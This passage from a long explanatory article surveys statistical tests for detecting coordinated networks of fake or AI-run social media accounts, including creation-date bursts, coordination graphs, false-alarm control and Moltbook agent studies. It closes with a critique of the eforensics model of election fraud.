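where h is the number of accounts created on a given day and $p_{fa}$ is the false-alarm setting. The sum covers 54 days, so the threshold is a fixed multiple of their average:

| False-alarm setting | Threshold, as a multiple of the average | Bursts found | Days expected if counts varied like radar noise |
|---|---|---|---|
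| 0.25 | 1.40 | 51 | about 910 |
| 0.30 | 1.22 | 112 | about 1,100 |
| 0.35 | 1.06 | 669 | about 1,280 |

In radar, a setting of 0.25 means that noise alone should cross the threshold a quarter of the time. Account creation varies much less from day to day than radar noise does, as the last two columns show, so the settings are better understood as three levels of sensitivity than as false positive rates. Bellutta and Carley chose them by eye to capture very tall spikes, clear but smaller ones, and some that a person might dismiss as noise.

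The method can miss fairly large networks. The ten-year histogram averages at most 5,800 accounts a day. At that level, an operator would have to create more than 1,250 accounts in one day to cross the middle threshold on their own. Bellutta and Carley note that reports on influence campaigns usually describe hundreds of accounts. About 350 accounts would be enough at the most sensitive setting, but the analyst would then have 669 suspicious days to investigate. The method also uses data from the month after each burst, so it cannot currently detect a burst on the day it happens.

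### What distinguished the burst accounts

Bellutta and Carley then compared accounts created on burst days with those created on other days, allowing for the age of the accounts. They measured each difference in standard deviations of the daily figures:

| Accounts created on the same day | Setting 0.25 | Setting 0.30 | Setting 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the accounts they interacted with | +1.38 | +1.11 | +0.46 |
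| Similarity of their hashtags | +2.11 (not significant) | +0.97 | +0.19 |
| Disagreement about mail-in voting | −2.55 | −1.42 | −0.34 |
| Disagreement about wearing masks | −1.84 | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| Share scored as likely bots | +0.41 | +0.31 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Share linking to low-credibility sites | +0.53 (not significant) | +0.73 | +0.41 |

Accounts created in bursts were more alike on every measure, although some of the differences could be due to chance. They also communicated more with one another. But the effects look larger in this table than they are in practice, because the daily figures vary little. At the middle setting, disagreement about mail-in voting fell by 0.009 from an average of 0.283. The share of accounts linking to low-credibility sites rose by 0.4 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and the share of likely bots rose by 1.6 points from 15.2%.

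The bot figures suggest that most of the extra accounts on burst days belonged to real people. A day that crosses the middle threshold has at least 22% more new accounts than the days around it. If all the extra accounts were bots, the share of bots would roughly double, to about 30%. The measured share rose by only 1.6 points. The bot detector used a strict cutoff and probably missed some bots, but it would have to have missed most of them for all the extra accounts to be bots.

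News events explain part of the excess. Ten of the 51 tallest bursts came in the days after the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, when many people had an ordinary reason to join Twitter. These people may have joined for similar reasons and followed similar accounts, which would make their accounts look alike even if no operator controlled them.

Bellutta and Carley warn that platforms cannot use the method on its own, because it would catch genuine users too. *Account Creation Bursts Suggest Influence Campaign Coordination* (Bellutta, 2023), a shorter summary, proposes that platforms temporarily recommend posts from burst accounts less often while they gather more evidence. This is milder than suspending the accounts, but on these figures most of the people affected would be innocent.

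### The Star Wars and Bursty botnets

Two older botnets left much clearer traces of mass production. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (Echeverria, Besel and Zhou, 2017) describes how researchers came across the first, more than 350,000 accounts that posted random quotations from *Star Wars* novels. About half of the tweets carried location tags, which filled two rectangles on a map of Europe and North America, with points spread evenly across cities, deserts and open sea. Real users' tweets cluster where people live, so even a rough null model would rule out this pattern.

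The Star Wars accounts were also all created in June and July 2013. Twitter issued account numbers roughly in order, so their numbers all fell between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. Most had posted only in their first few minutes.

That last habit led Echeverria and colleagues to the second botnet. They searched for accounts that had tweeted at least three times in their first hour and never again. They found the Star Wars bots as a cluster in the account numbers, and a larger cluster among accounts created in February and March 2012. The larger cluster was the Bursty botnet, more than 500,000 accounts that had posted links for a spam and phishing campaign, mostly within two minutes of their creation.

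A plain histogram of new accounts might not have exposed the botnet. About 21 million accounts had numbers in the same range, so the botnet increased registrations by only about 2.5% on average. It became obvious once the researchers looked only at accounts with the same odd posting history, which left few honest accounts to hide it. The same approach should help with smaller networks. An analyst can count creation dates within one political conversation, or among accounts that share some other feature, instead of across a whole platform.

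The Vlasikha test suggests another way to find small batches. An analyst could list the accounts in a conversation by creation date, note which side each supports, and look for long runs. Suppose a conversation includes 1,000 accounts created over ten years, about one every four days, and 40% support a proposal. If an operator creates 15 supportive personas in one afternoon, they will probably be next to each other in the list. Under the formula for ballots, the probability of a run of 15 occurring by chance is about 1 in 1,600. The same 15 accounts would make no visible difference to a platform's daily total of new accounts. This use of the test is only an analogy, and 15 real supporters who joined on the same afternoon would produce the same run.

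### What the test can detect about AI personas

Testing account creation dates is useful for detecting AI personas because the test does not depend on what they write. A language model can give 500 personas different opinions, jobs and spelling mistakes, but the operator still has to obtain 500 accounts. The test would work equally well if people wrote every post, so a burst of new accounts cannot show that a language model was involved.

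Mass registration is still common. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* reports a median gap of 8.9 seconds between the creation of one coordinated account and the next. The gap is short partly because there were so many accounts. If the operators had created all 734,173 at random times over the study's 23 months, the median gap would have been about 57 seconds. The reported gap is about a sixth of that, which is consistent with bulk registration, though sign-ups by ordinary users also cluster at busy times of day. Most of these accounts were commercial spam, and political claims made up only 0.038% of their posts. The researchers found the accounts through repeated text, so the sample provides little evidence about how operators acquire personas that vary their wording.

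Small networks can also show other signs of mass production. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes 68 accounts that promoted a political candidate, 21 of which had usernames made up of "user" and 12 to 14 digits. Honest people who never choose a username may have similar ones, so the pattern is weak evidence against any single account. It is stronger evidence when nearly a third of a group shares it and the accounts also post the same material.

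### Bought, hijacked and long-held accounts

An operator who buys ready-made accounts doesn't have to create them in a batch, although the seller may have done so. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, describes a large market in the text-message codes that platforms require for registration. A code for X cost about 10 US cents on average. Some small sellers also resell existing accounts, or create accounts by hand and keep them active until they find a buyer.

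Accounts opened with purchased codes are still new, so the burst remains visible. An operator can hide it by buying older accounts, whose creation dates may have nothing to do with the campaign. Even when purchased accounts come from one batch, the batch may identify the seller rather than the operator, because two unrelated customers could hold accounts created on the same day.

Some operators create accounts long before they need them. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government and spread AI-generated videos. The researchers judged that an Israeli government agency or its contractor was most likely responsible. The accounts were created in 2023, but almost none posted until January 2025. Even if the operator had created them all on one day, they would have made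 up less than 1% of the accounts created on an average day in Bellutta and Carley's data.

The shared creation year helped investigators recognise the network, along with other clues, including stolen profile pictures, identical strings of hashtags and an unusual choice of posting software. A histogram of when accounts first became active would have been more revealing than one of creation dates, because nearly all of them ended their long silence at about the same time.

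The creation test can't detect hijacked accounts, because they have real owners and authentic creation dates. In spring 2026, a Russian campaign took over hundreds of Bluesky accounts, many of them belonging to American journalists, academics and filmmakers, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026). Bluesky said that most of the accounts were older and dormant, but some were active. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) describes an owner whose account posted a false story about Ukraine and was suspended while she was on holiday. Flagging such an account is correct in one sense, since the post came from a propaganda campaign, but suspending it penalizes the owner, who was a victim of the hijacking.

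When accounts' creation dates are uninformative, an analyst can look for sudden changes in behaviour instead. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, converted each account's history into a string of symbols for actions such as posting, replying and pausing, and for types of content such as links and images. They cut the string into segments and measured how much each differed from the ones before it. Genuine accounts usually changed moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, possibly because their operators had given them a new purpose.

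The data included 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write their posts. Their patterns of posting, replying and pausing changed about as much as those of real people, but the kinds of content they posted changed more. This is direct evidence about accounts that use a language model, but it comes from a single botnet, which promoted cryptocurrency scams rather than politics. The method also needs enough activity after the change to compare with earlier activity, and a hijacked account may post only one video before its owner or the platform notices.

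## Tests for accounts that behave too much alike

When an operator's accounts differ in age, creation dates are little help, but the accounts may still share the same links, use the same hashtags or post at the same moments more often than unconnected people would. To find such accounts, analysts build a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. The closest equivalent in an election would be a search for polling stations whose returns are suspiciously similar. Researchers developed these methods for social media, so the methods have a longer record on real accounts than the turnout tests do.

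### Building the network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that later studies have reused. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour that unconnected people would be unlikely to have in common, such as the links they share.
2. List how often each account used each item, after leaving out accounts with too little activity to compare.
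3. Score every pair of accounts by how similar their lists are.
4. Remove the weak links between accounts and keep the strong ones.
5. Read off the clusters, which are the groups of accounts that the remaining links connect.

Pacheco and colleagues tried this on five sets of Twitter data, with a different trace each time:

| Trace | Subject | Pairs they kept | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames that accounts passed between them | No single subject | All pairs that shared a username | 7,879 accounts, some of which were seizing other people's usernames |
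| Images | Hong Kong protests | Most similar 1% | 315 accounts in one pro-protest and two anti-protest clusters |
| Sequences of hashtags | 2018 US midterm elections | All pairs with an identical sequence of at least five in a day | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets | The White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria | Most similar 0.5% | Clusters for and against the group |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrencies | Most similar 0.5% | Apparent price manipulation, spam and advertising |

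They chose hashtag sequences because they expected operators to paraphrase their messages with language models such as GPT-2. A paraphrased post would probably keep its hashtags, since the operator needs them to reach the intended audience. The largest hashtag cluster on one day contained 404 accounts that were coordinated but not necessarily fake. They were using Backfire Trump, an app that posted to President Trump on its users' behalf after gun deaths.

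Small choices in preparing the data can determine whether a test detects a network at all. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* removed emoji, links, spaces, mentions and invisible characters before comparing texts. After this clean-up, the most common message accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly beforehand.

Posting times have a similar problem. Many analysts divide the day into fixed slots and look for accounts that did the same thing in the same slot. Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2022), in *A Synchronized Action Framework for Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, point out that if one five-minute slot ends at 1:05, posts at 1:04 and 1:06 do not count as a match. When posts are spread evenly over time, fixed slots miss half the pairs less than five minutes apart. Magelinski and colleagues avoid this by measuring the time between posts directly.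 They also keep several kinds of trace in one network, because an operator may have some accounts push a hashtag and others push a link.

### Three accounts and three links

To score a pair, analysts often use cosine similarity, which compares the mix of items that two accounts used. Sharing a rare item should count for more than sharing a popular one, so they first give each item a weight. If n of the N accounts in the data used an item, its weight is

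$$w = \log_{10}\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

Suppose 1,000 accounts take part in a conversation. Three of them, Anna, Ben and Cara, shared these links:

| | News story | Petition | Obscure blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that shared it | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Weight | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Anna's shares | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's shares | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara's shares | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each number of shares by the link's weight gives Anna the list (0.90, 0, 2), Ben (0.90, 1, 0) and Cara (0, 1, 2). The similarity of accounts a and b is then

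$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if they shared the same links in the same proportions. For Anna and Cara, the top of the fraction is 2 × 2 = 4 and the bottom is 2.19 × 2.24 = 4.91, so the score is 0.82.

| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.90 | 0.28 |
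| Anna and Cara | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Anna and Ben look most alike without weights, but only because they both shared a news story that half the accounts in the conversation shared. Adding weights makes Anna and Cara stand out instead, because they both shared a blog post that only eight other accounts shared. This is still poor evidence that they have the same operator, since they might be friends. It also depends on very few shares, which is why Pacheco and colleagues left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets when they compared retweets.

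If the analyst removes all links weaker than 0.8, only Anna and Cara remain connected. In the simplest kind of clustering, all accounts joined by a chain of links form a cluster. If Cara also had a strong link to Dan, all three would be in one cluster, even if Anna and Dan had never shared any of the same content. Large clusters therefore need checking before all their members are treated as one operation.

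### Where to set the cut-off

The easiest cut-off keeps a fixed percentage of pairs. Its main weakness is that it keeps some pairs even when no accounts are coordinated. For example, 1,000 unconnected accounts form 499,500 pairs, and a 0.5% cut-off would keep about 2,500 of them. Pacheco and colleagues recommended checking the clusters by hand and left a proper null model to future work. The shuffling method of Silva and colleagues, described earlier, is one attempt to provide such a model.

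A stricter percentage removes more coincidental matches, but not people who really are organised. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 4.5 million tweets from late 2023. They used five traces and kept only the most similar 0.001% of pairs for each. With 49,333 accounts, this leaves at most about 12,000 pairs per trace out of 1.2 billion. They identified 11 groups with 541 accounts in total. The widely shared misleading claims came from three of the groups, while the others mostly posted advocacy, messages of religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

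Broniatowski (2021), in *Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook*, tried to derive the cut-off from the data instead. He collected eight sets of posts from Facebook pages and groups, and measured the time between one share of a link and the next. In every set, many of these gaps clustered around 14 seconds and many others around 40 seconds. He modelled each cluster with a Poisson distribution and treated the faster one as coordinated. For a gap of x seconds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of coordination is then

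$$\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_2(x)} \approx 25.8 - 1.04x$$

which is positive when the gap is less than about 25 seconds. Broniatowski linked two pages if their average log-odds were significantly above zero, after correcting for the number of pairs he had tested. Because the formula is a straight line, this amounts to asking whether the average gap between the two pages' shares is reliably under 25 seconds. A pair that posted 100 links in the same second and one link an hour apart would have an average of about 36 seconds and would fail.

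The statistical basis for the 25-second figure is also weaker than it looks. The analysis doesn't show that pages sharing a link 40 seconds apart are acting independently. A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a fixed period. If links arrived independently at a steady rate, the waiting times between them would follow an exponential distribution. The 25-second figure reasonably describes fast sharing on Facebook in 2021, but the significance test makes it seem more precise than it is.

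The most connected pages included groups of apparently local news outlets, such as Current in Zionsville and Current in Carmel, or Gi Dudley News and Gi Oxford News. Broniatowski took this as a sign that someone was distributing content centrally. If one publisher openly owns the outlets in each group, Broniatowski would be right, but the coordination would be innocent.

A matched group of ordinary users gives a more direct estimate of how many innocent accounts a cut-off would flag. Schoch and colleagues linked accounts that posted or retweeted the same message within a minute of each other. For retweets, they required this to happen at least ten times. They gathered 46 campaigns, 45 from Twitter's releases and one by South Korea's secret service, and analysed the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. On average, the method linked 74% of a campaign's accounts to at least one other account in the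 same campaign. False positives among matched users increased only when the researchers made the time window much longer, and they considered any window under eight hours reasonable.

The network can also show connections between accounts whose opinions make them seem unrelated. In the Internet Research Agency's US campaign, some accounts posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others as Trump supporters, yet most of them belonged to one large cluster.

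The 74% figure has two limitations. Schoch and colleagues built matched groups for only six cases, so the false positive rate for most of the 33 campaigns is unknown. Twitter may also have found some campaigns by looking for synchronised posts, in which case a test for synchronised posts would do well on them. The South Korean campaign is a useful check on this second problem because investigators found its account names on secret service agents' laptops.

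Ordinary populations can differ greatly. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* classed an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts contained wording that several accounts shared and at least one of them used repeatedly. Over one month, this rule flagged 63.0% of the Chinese-language accounts in the data and 10.7% of the Japanese-language ones. Some of the Japanese-language accounts were probably automated too, so 10.7% is not a false positive rate, but it is too high to treat every flagged account as part of an operation. X's suspensions offer some support for the rule. The company had suspended 97% of the flagged Chinese-language accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the others.

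A cut-off set at a fixed percentage is good enough for deciding which accounts to read first, but an analyst who already has suspects should use a matched group to set it.

### Detecting a campaign while it is running

In the studies of exposed campaigns, the researchers already know which accounts belong to the operation, an advantage that a platform's staff don't have. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested how well coordination networks work without that knowledge. They used ten state-backed campaigns and four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security academics, and random users.

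For each community, the researchers built six networks a day from retweets and from accounts that shared the same text, retweets, hashtags, mentions or links within a minute. They summarised each network with seven numbers, such as the size of its largest cluster. They then trained a classifier on the previous 60 days and used it to classify whether the community's latest activity looked like a campaign.

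They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of campaign activity that the classifier flags. Recall is an estimate of the test's power. These are the results when each network covered a week of activity:

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New activity from campaigns it had trained on | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
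| Unfamiliar campaigns, when 5 of 20 communities in training were campaigns | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar campaigns, when 2 of 20 communities in training were campaigns | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can find a new operation. On unfamiliar campaigns, about four in ten flags were wrong in the better case, and about seven in ten were wrong when campaigns were rarer. Daily networks gave somewhat better results in that setting, with an F1 score of 0.52. Campaigns would be much rarer still on a real platform, and Vargas and colleagues concluded that the classifier was not ready for use at scale.

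Detection is difficult partly because campaigns coordinate in different ways. One Saudi campaign posted identical text for most of 2018, then stopped and relied on shared links and hashtags. A classifier trained on one operator's habits may miss another's. It also has only a few days of activity to work from, whereas someone studying an exposed campaign can combine several years of posts into one network.

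Ordinary communities coordinate too, especially around major events. The classifier misclassified members of Congress as a disinformation campaign when they reacted to the State of the Union address in February 2019, and again when the president declared a national emergency that month. It did the same with British members of Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. But seven of the ten days it misclassified most often had no obvious event and fairly little coordinated activity, so an analyst could not fix the problem just by ignoring busy news days.

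Detecting campaigns on a real platform is even harder than this test. Vargas and colleagues gave the classifier ready-made communities in which either everyone or no one belonged to a campaign. A platform would first have to work out which of its millions of accounts form a group, and that group could include 20 personas among 2,000 genuine activists.

### Coordination without automation

A coordination network shows that accounts behave alike, but not whether software or people control them. In September 2020, the Washington Post reported that an affiliate of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, was paying teenagers in Phoenix to post political messages. Some of the messages made false claims about Covid-19 and electoral fraud. The Observatory on Social Media's *Coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives in the 2020 US election* describes the analysis the newspaper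 requested.

Researchers at Indiana University's observatory started with a list of suspected Twitter accounts. They added any account that had recently posted text identical to that of at least two accounts on the list, then repeated the search with the longer list. They ended up with 35 accounts and 4,401 tweets containing duplicated text. Of the 467 messages that appeared more than once, 188 came from more than one account. About 95% of the tweets were replies to news organisations.

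Botometer, the observatory's bot-detection tool, gave many of the accounts high scores, although the Post reported that people ran at least some of them. The teenagers reportedly copied messages from a shared source and made small changes. An investigator who relied on the bot scores might have looked for a program that did not exist. The network still warranted investigation even though real teenagers were typing, because someone was paying them to pose as independent voices.

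Searches also commonly miss coordinated accounts that look human. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts had low scores, like those of human users, so a search limited to likely bots would have missed them.

### When language models write the posts

Schoch and colleagues attribute the repeated messages in older campaigns to hired workers who reused text to save effort. These workers don't necessarily care about the cause, and their employer cannot watch them closely. Language models largely remove this reason for copying.

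Operators' methods appear to have changed. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared influence operations from 2016 and 2024. Retweets made up much of the activity in 2016 but had almost disappeared by 2024, when posts expressed similar ideas in different words. Language models would produce this pattern, so the study inferred that they were used, but it could not confirm this. Bot detectors also need updating. *TeleTwin* (2026), which presents a simulated version of Telegram for testing detectors, cites an experiment in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate on a simulated botnet run by language models.

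An analyst can still compare the meaning of posts by using an embedding model, a program that turns each post into a long list of numbers so that paraphrases get similar lists. Cosine similarity then works as it did for Anna, Ben and Cara, except that two posts can get a high score without sharing a phrase.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to a simulated influence operation. They created a social network of 50 AI agents. They told ten agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. Half of the 40 leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. At each of 50 steps, every agent chose whether to post, comment, share or follow someone.

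The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the ten campaign agents knew their goal but not who their teammates were. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, the most organised, they reviewed their results every five steps and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a joint strategy.

| Campaign agents | Goal only | Goal and list of teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
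|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the network between them | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | not reported |
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten agents can have 90 one-way links, so a density of 0.74 means about 67 exist, and 0.89 means about 80. Clustering measures how often two agents linked to the same third agent are also linked to each other. The network was about as tight when agents were only told who their teammates were as when they held regular strategy sessions.

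The first column matters more for detection. Agents that did not know their teammates still directed 82% of their reshares to one another, and their posts were almost as similar as those of agents with a joint strategy. These tests could therefore detect a network of AI personas even if its operator never arranged for the accounts to cooperate.

The same result also suggests a risk of false positives, because ten real supporters of a candidate would have a common goal too and could start sharing each other's posts without being introduced. The simulation cannot show how well the test would separate such supporters from AI personas, because its ordinary agents included both supporters and opponents, and none had been told to campaign. A fairer comparison would use ordinary agents who were enthusiastic about the same candidate. The campaign agents also had similar instructions, which probably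 made their posts more alike than those of personas with carefully varied profiles.

### AI agents on a real platform

In 2026, researchers began building coordination networks from real accounts run by AI agents. They used data from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site only for AI agents that launched that January. Because Moltbook's users are openly artificial, these data can test how well the methods work on AI-run accounts, but not whether they can find hidden political personas.

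Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked for signs that several of the site's 27,269 agents had the same owner. They found at least one sign for 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. In the clearest case, 136 agents posted an identically worded instruction to create a cryptocurrency token, 2,411 times in total. Another group of 141 agents had names that differed only by a number. The researchers also compared when agents were active, using ten-minute windows. For one pair, at least one agent was active in 64 windows, and both were active in 61 of them.

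The 13.7% is a rough figure. One of the four signs was an agent commenting on its own posts, which isn't evidence of a connection with any other agent. As many as 1,183 of the 3,734 may have been counted for that reason alone. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that matching names and times may miss more sophisticated coordination. About half of all comments on the site were exact duplicates, so using language models doesn't guarantee variety.

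In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a network from a month of Moltbook data. They linked agents when at least five had commented or voted on the same post or comment within ten minutes. About 97% of the agents in the network belonged to a single cluster, and the average agent had links to about 50 others. The network is therefore of little use for separating one operator's agents from everyone else's.

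The site's speed helps to explain this. Zhang and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within 16 seconds and 90% of posts received their first reply within a minute. A ten-minute window is therefore very loose for software that responds at once, although it would be fairly strict for people. Stricter criteria for linking agents, such as requiring two agents to act together on many posts, would help, but the analyst would need to set them by comparing agents with other agents.

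Neither study had a confirmed list of which AI agents belonged to which owner. Mukherjee and colleagues used Moltbook's spam labels as a substitute, and warn that these include both false positives and false negatives. The studies can therefore describe suspicious groups of agents, but they cannot show how many real operations the tests would miss or how many independent agents they would wrongly flag.

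## False alarms and how to set a threshold

A test that wrongly flags only 1% of honest accounts can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are AI personas, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the other accounts. It flags 8,000 personas and 9,900 real people.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the proportion of personas π, the test's power s and its false positive rate f:

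$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Personas per million accounts | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15% | 8,000 | 148,500 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

The last row uses the same test as the second, but personas are ten times rarer. With 10,000 personas, the analyst would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,350 for 95% of flags to be correct.

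Error rates of 1% and 15% are both realistic. Schoch and colleagues' one-minute test wrongly linked about 1% of matched ordinary users. The classifier that Vargas and colleagues tested on unfamiliar campaigns did much worse. It wrongly flagged about 20% of ordinary activity in both versions of the test, assuming the test data had the same mix of campaigns and ordinary communities as the training data. But its precision was much lower in the version with fewer campaigns.

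A second test can greatly reduce false alarms. If it has the same 80% power and 1% false positive rate, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, 6,400 personas and only 99 real people will fail both. But if the same innocent behaviour, such as enthusiastic campaigning, triggers both tests, many of the 9,900 real people who failed the first will also fail the second.

### Testing 50 million pairs

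This problem is larger for coordination tests because they compare pairs of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. In the earlier example with flat posting rates, two unconnected accounts coincided at least five times on about one day in 3,600. Among 50 million such pairs, about 14,000 would do so each day.

| Coincidences in one day | Probability for one unconnected pair | Pairs expected among 50 million |
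|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 3,600 | 14,000 |
| 6 or more | 1 in 39,000 | 1,300 |
| 7 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 100 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 7 million | 7 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 2 billion | 0.02 |

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of even one false alarm among 50 million pairs can flag only results with a probability below one in a billion. Two accounts would need ten coincidences in a day to be flagged, so many real networks would go undetected.

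False-discovery control is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all flags. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst calculates a p-value for each pair, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The analyst then ranks the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest. With m pairs and a target share of q, the analyst finds the largest rank k for which

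$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

and flags the first k pairs.

Suppose one operator runs 100 of the 10,000 accounts, and every pair of those 100 coincides at least seven times. That gives 4,950 pairs, and about 100 pairs of unconnected people also reach seven coincidences by chance. With a target of 5%, the cut-off for these 5,050 pairs is about 1 in 200,000, so seven coincidences are enough to flag a pair. About 2% of the flagged pairs are false alarms.

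False alarms make up a much larger share of flagged accounts than of flagged pairs. The correct pairs involve only 100 personas, while the 100 wrong pairs involve nearly 200 real people, or about two thirds of all flagged accounts. Ignoring isolated pairs would remove most of these people, because each persona is linked to 99 others and most of the real people are linked to only one other account.

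The procedure's guarantee also requires the tests to be independent, or to depend on one another only in certain ways. Tests of pairs that share an account are not independent. A stricter version of the procedure allows for any kind of dependence, and in this example it would require eight coincidences instead of seven.

None of these corrections can fix a wrong null model. If all 10,000 people post only during the same eight hours, about 500 pairs, rather than 0.02, would have ten or more coincidences by chance. Even the Bonferroni correction would then flag hundreds of pairs of strangers. In election forensics, a model called eforensics is a prominent example of the same weakness.

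### How eforensics estimates fraud

Walter Mebane, who proposed the second-digit test, developed eforensics with colleagues to estimate how many votes are fraudulent. It builds on the simulations of stuffing and switching by Klimek and colleagues. *Developments in Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds* (Ferrari, McAlister and Mebane, 2018) describes it as a mixture model, which means it assumes that each precinct belongs to one of several hidden groups, in this case no fraud, incremental fraud or extreme fraud. The model estimates the size of each group and which group each precinct probably belongs to.

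The leader's votes follow the formula given earlier, except that the amounts of stuffing and switching can vary separately. Mebane calls stuffed votes "manufactured" and switched votes "stolen". Suppose officials in the invented precinct manufacture votes for a quarter of the absent voters and steal a quarter of the opposition's votes. This adds 150 manufactured votes and 60 stolen ones, which takes the leader from 160 of 400 votes to 370 of 550.

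The analyst sees only the final figures, and 370 of 550 votes could be an honest result in a place where the leader is popular and supporters are keen to vote. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model describes honest differences between precincts. Ferrari and colleagues simulated elections without fraud in which voters' characteristics affected turnout and support. When they included those characteristics in the model, it classed at most about 4% of precincts on average as having incremental fraud. When they left them out, the averages were 35% and 37% in the two sets of simulations. They acknowledged that analysts will hardly ever have precinct data that fully describe how people voted.

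### South Korea in 2020

After South Korea's parliamentary election in April 2020, Mebane published a working paper estimating that a significant share of the winning party's votes might be fraudulent. Politicians and online commentators used it to argue that the election was rigged. The country's Supreme Court investigated and found no evidence of misconduct, according to *A warning from Korea* by Votebeat, a nonprofit news organisation that covers election administration.

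Mebane had warned that frauds in the model's sense "may or may not be results of malfeasance and bad actions". But people discussing his paper in Korean used words for "fraud" that strongly imply intent. His data came from an anonymous source, and he said they seemed to be missing about 100,000 votes and an entire constituency. He later removed the paper from his website because it contained errors.

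Kim notes in *Demography, Early Voting, and Election Integrity in South Korea* that fraud claims there have mostly concerned early votes, which consistently favour the Democratic Party more than election-day votes do. This gap could arise without fraud, because people who vote early may differ from those who vote on election day.

The false alarm led to a petition for a full recount that more than 30,000 people signed, and officials counted ballots by hand in 2024 partly to answer such doubts. *Does Exposure to Election Fraud Research Undermine Confidence in Elections?* (Kuk, Lee and Rhee, 2024) tested the effect of such claims in a survey experiment. Votebeat reports that Korean voters who read a hypothetical claim by a prominent foreign academic that fraud was likely became more inclined to believe in fraud and less confident in the election.

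### Pennsylvania in 2024

In May 2025, Mebane applied the model to Pennsylvania's 2024 presidential election, using data from the Election Truth Alliance, a nonprofit that questioned Donald Trump's victory. He estimated 225,440 "fraudulent" votes, more than Trump's margin of 120,266, according to an extract in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *More on election fraud claims in Pennsylvania*. The model's range for this estimate was fairly narrow, from 207,757 to 252,978. But the range assumes the model is right, so it can be narrow even when the model is badly wrong.

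For *His model was built to detect voter fraud* (Votebeat, September 2026), Walker and Huseman consulted ten election and statistics experts, who all doubted that eforensics can accurately detect fraud in US elections. Three of them, Michael Alvarez, Justin Grimmer and Marc Meredith, ran the model on simulated data without fraud and obtained about as much "fraud" as Mebane had found in Pennsylvania. Meredith explained the Pennsylvania result more simply, by noting that registered Republicans had turned out at higher rates than registered Democrats in nearly every county, so precincts that favoured Trump tended to have high turnout too. Pennsylvania had also audited the results.

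Mebane acknowledged this possibility on page seven of his paper, writing that "maybe most or almost all of the incremental manufactured votes are false positives". His most conservative estimate was well below Trump's margin. He told Walker and Huseman that the simulation result was "no surprise", because data without deliberate fraud can still contain strong mobilisation or strategic voting. He also said that his critics had not seen his whole case, which he plans to present in a book.

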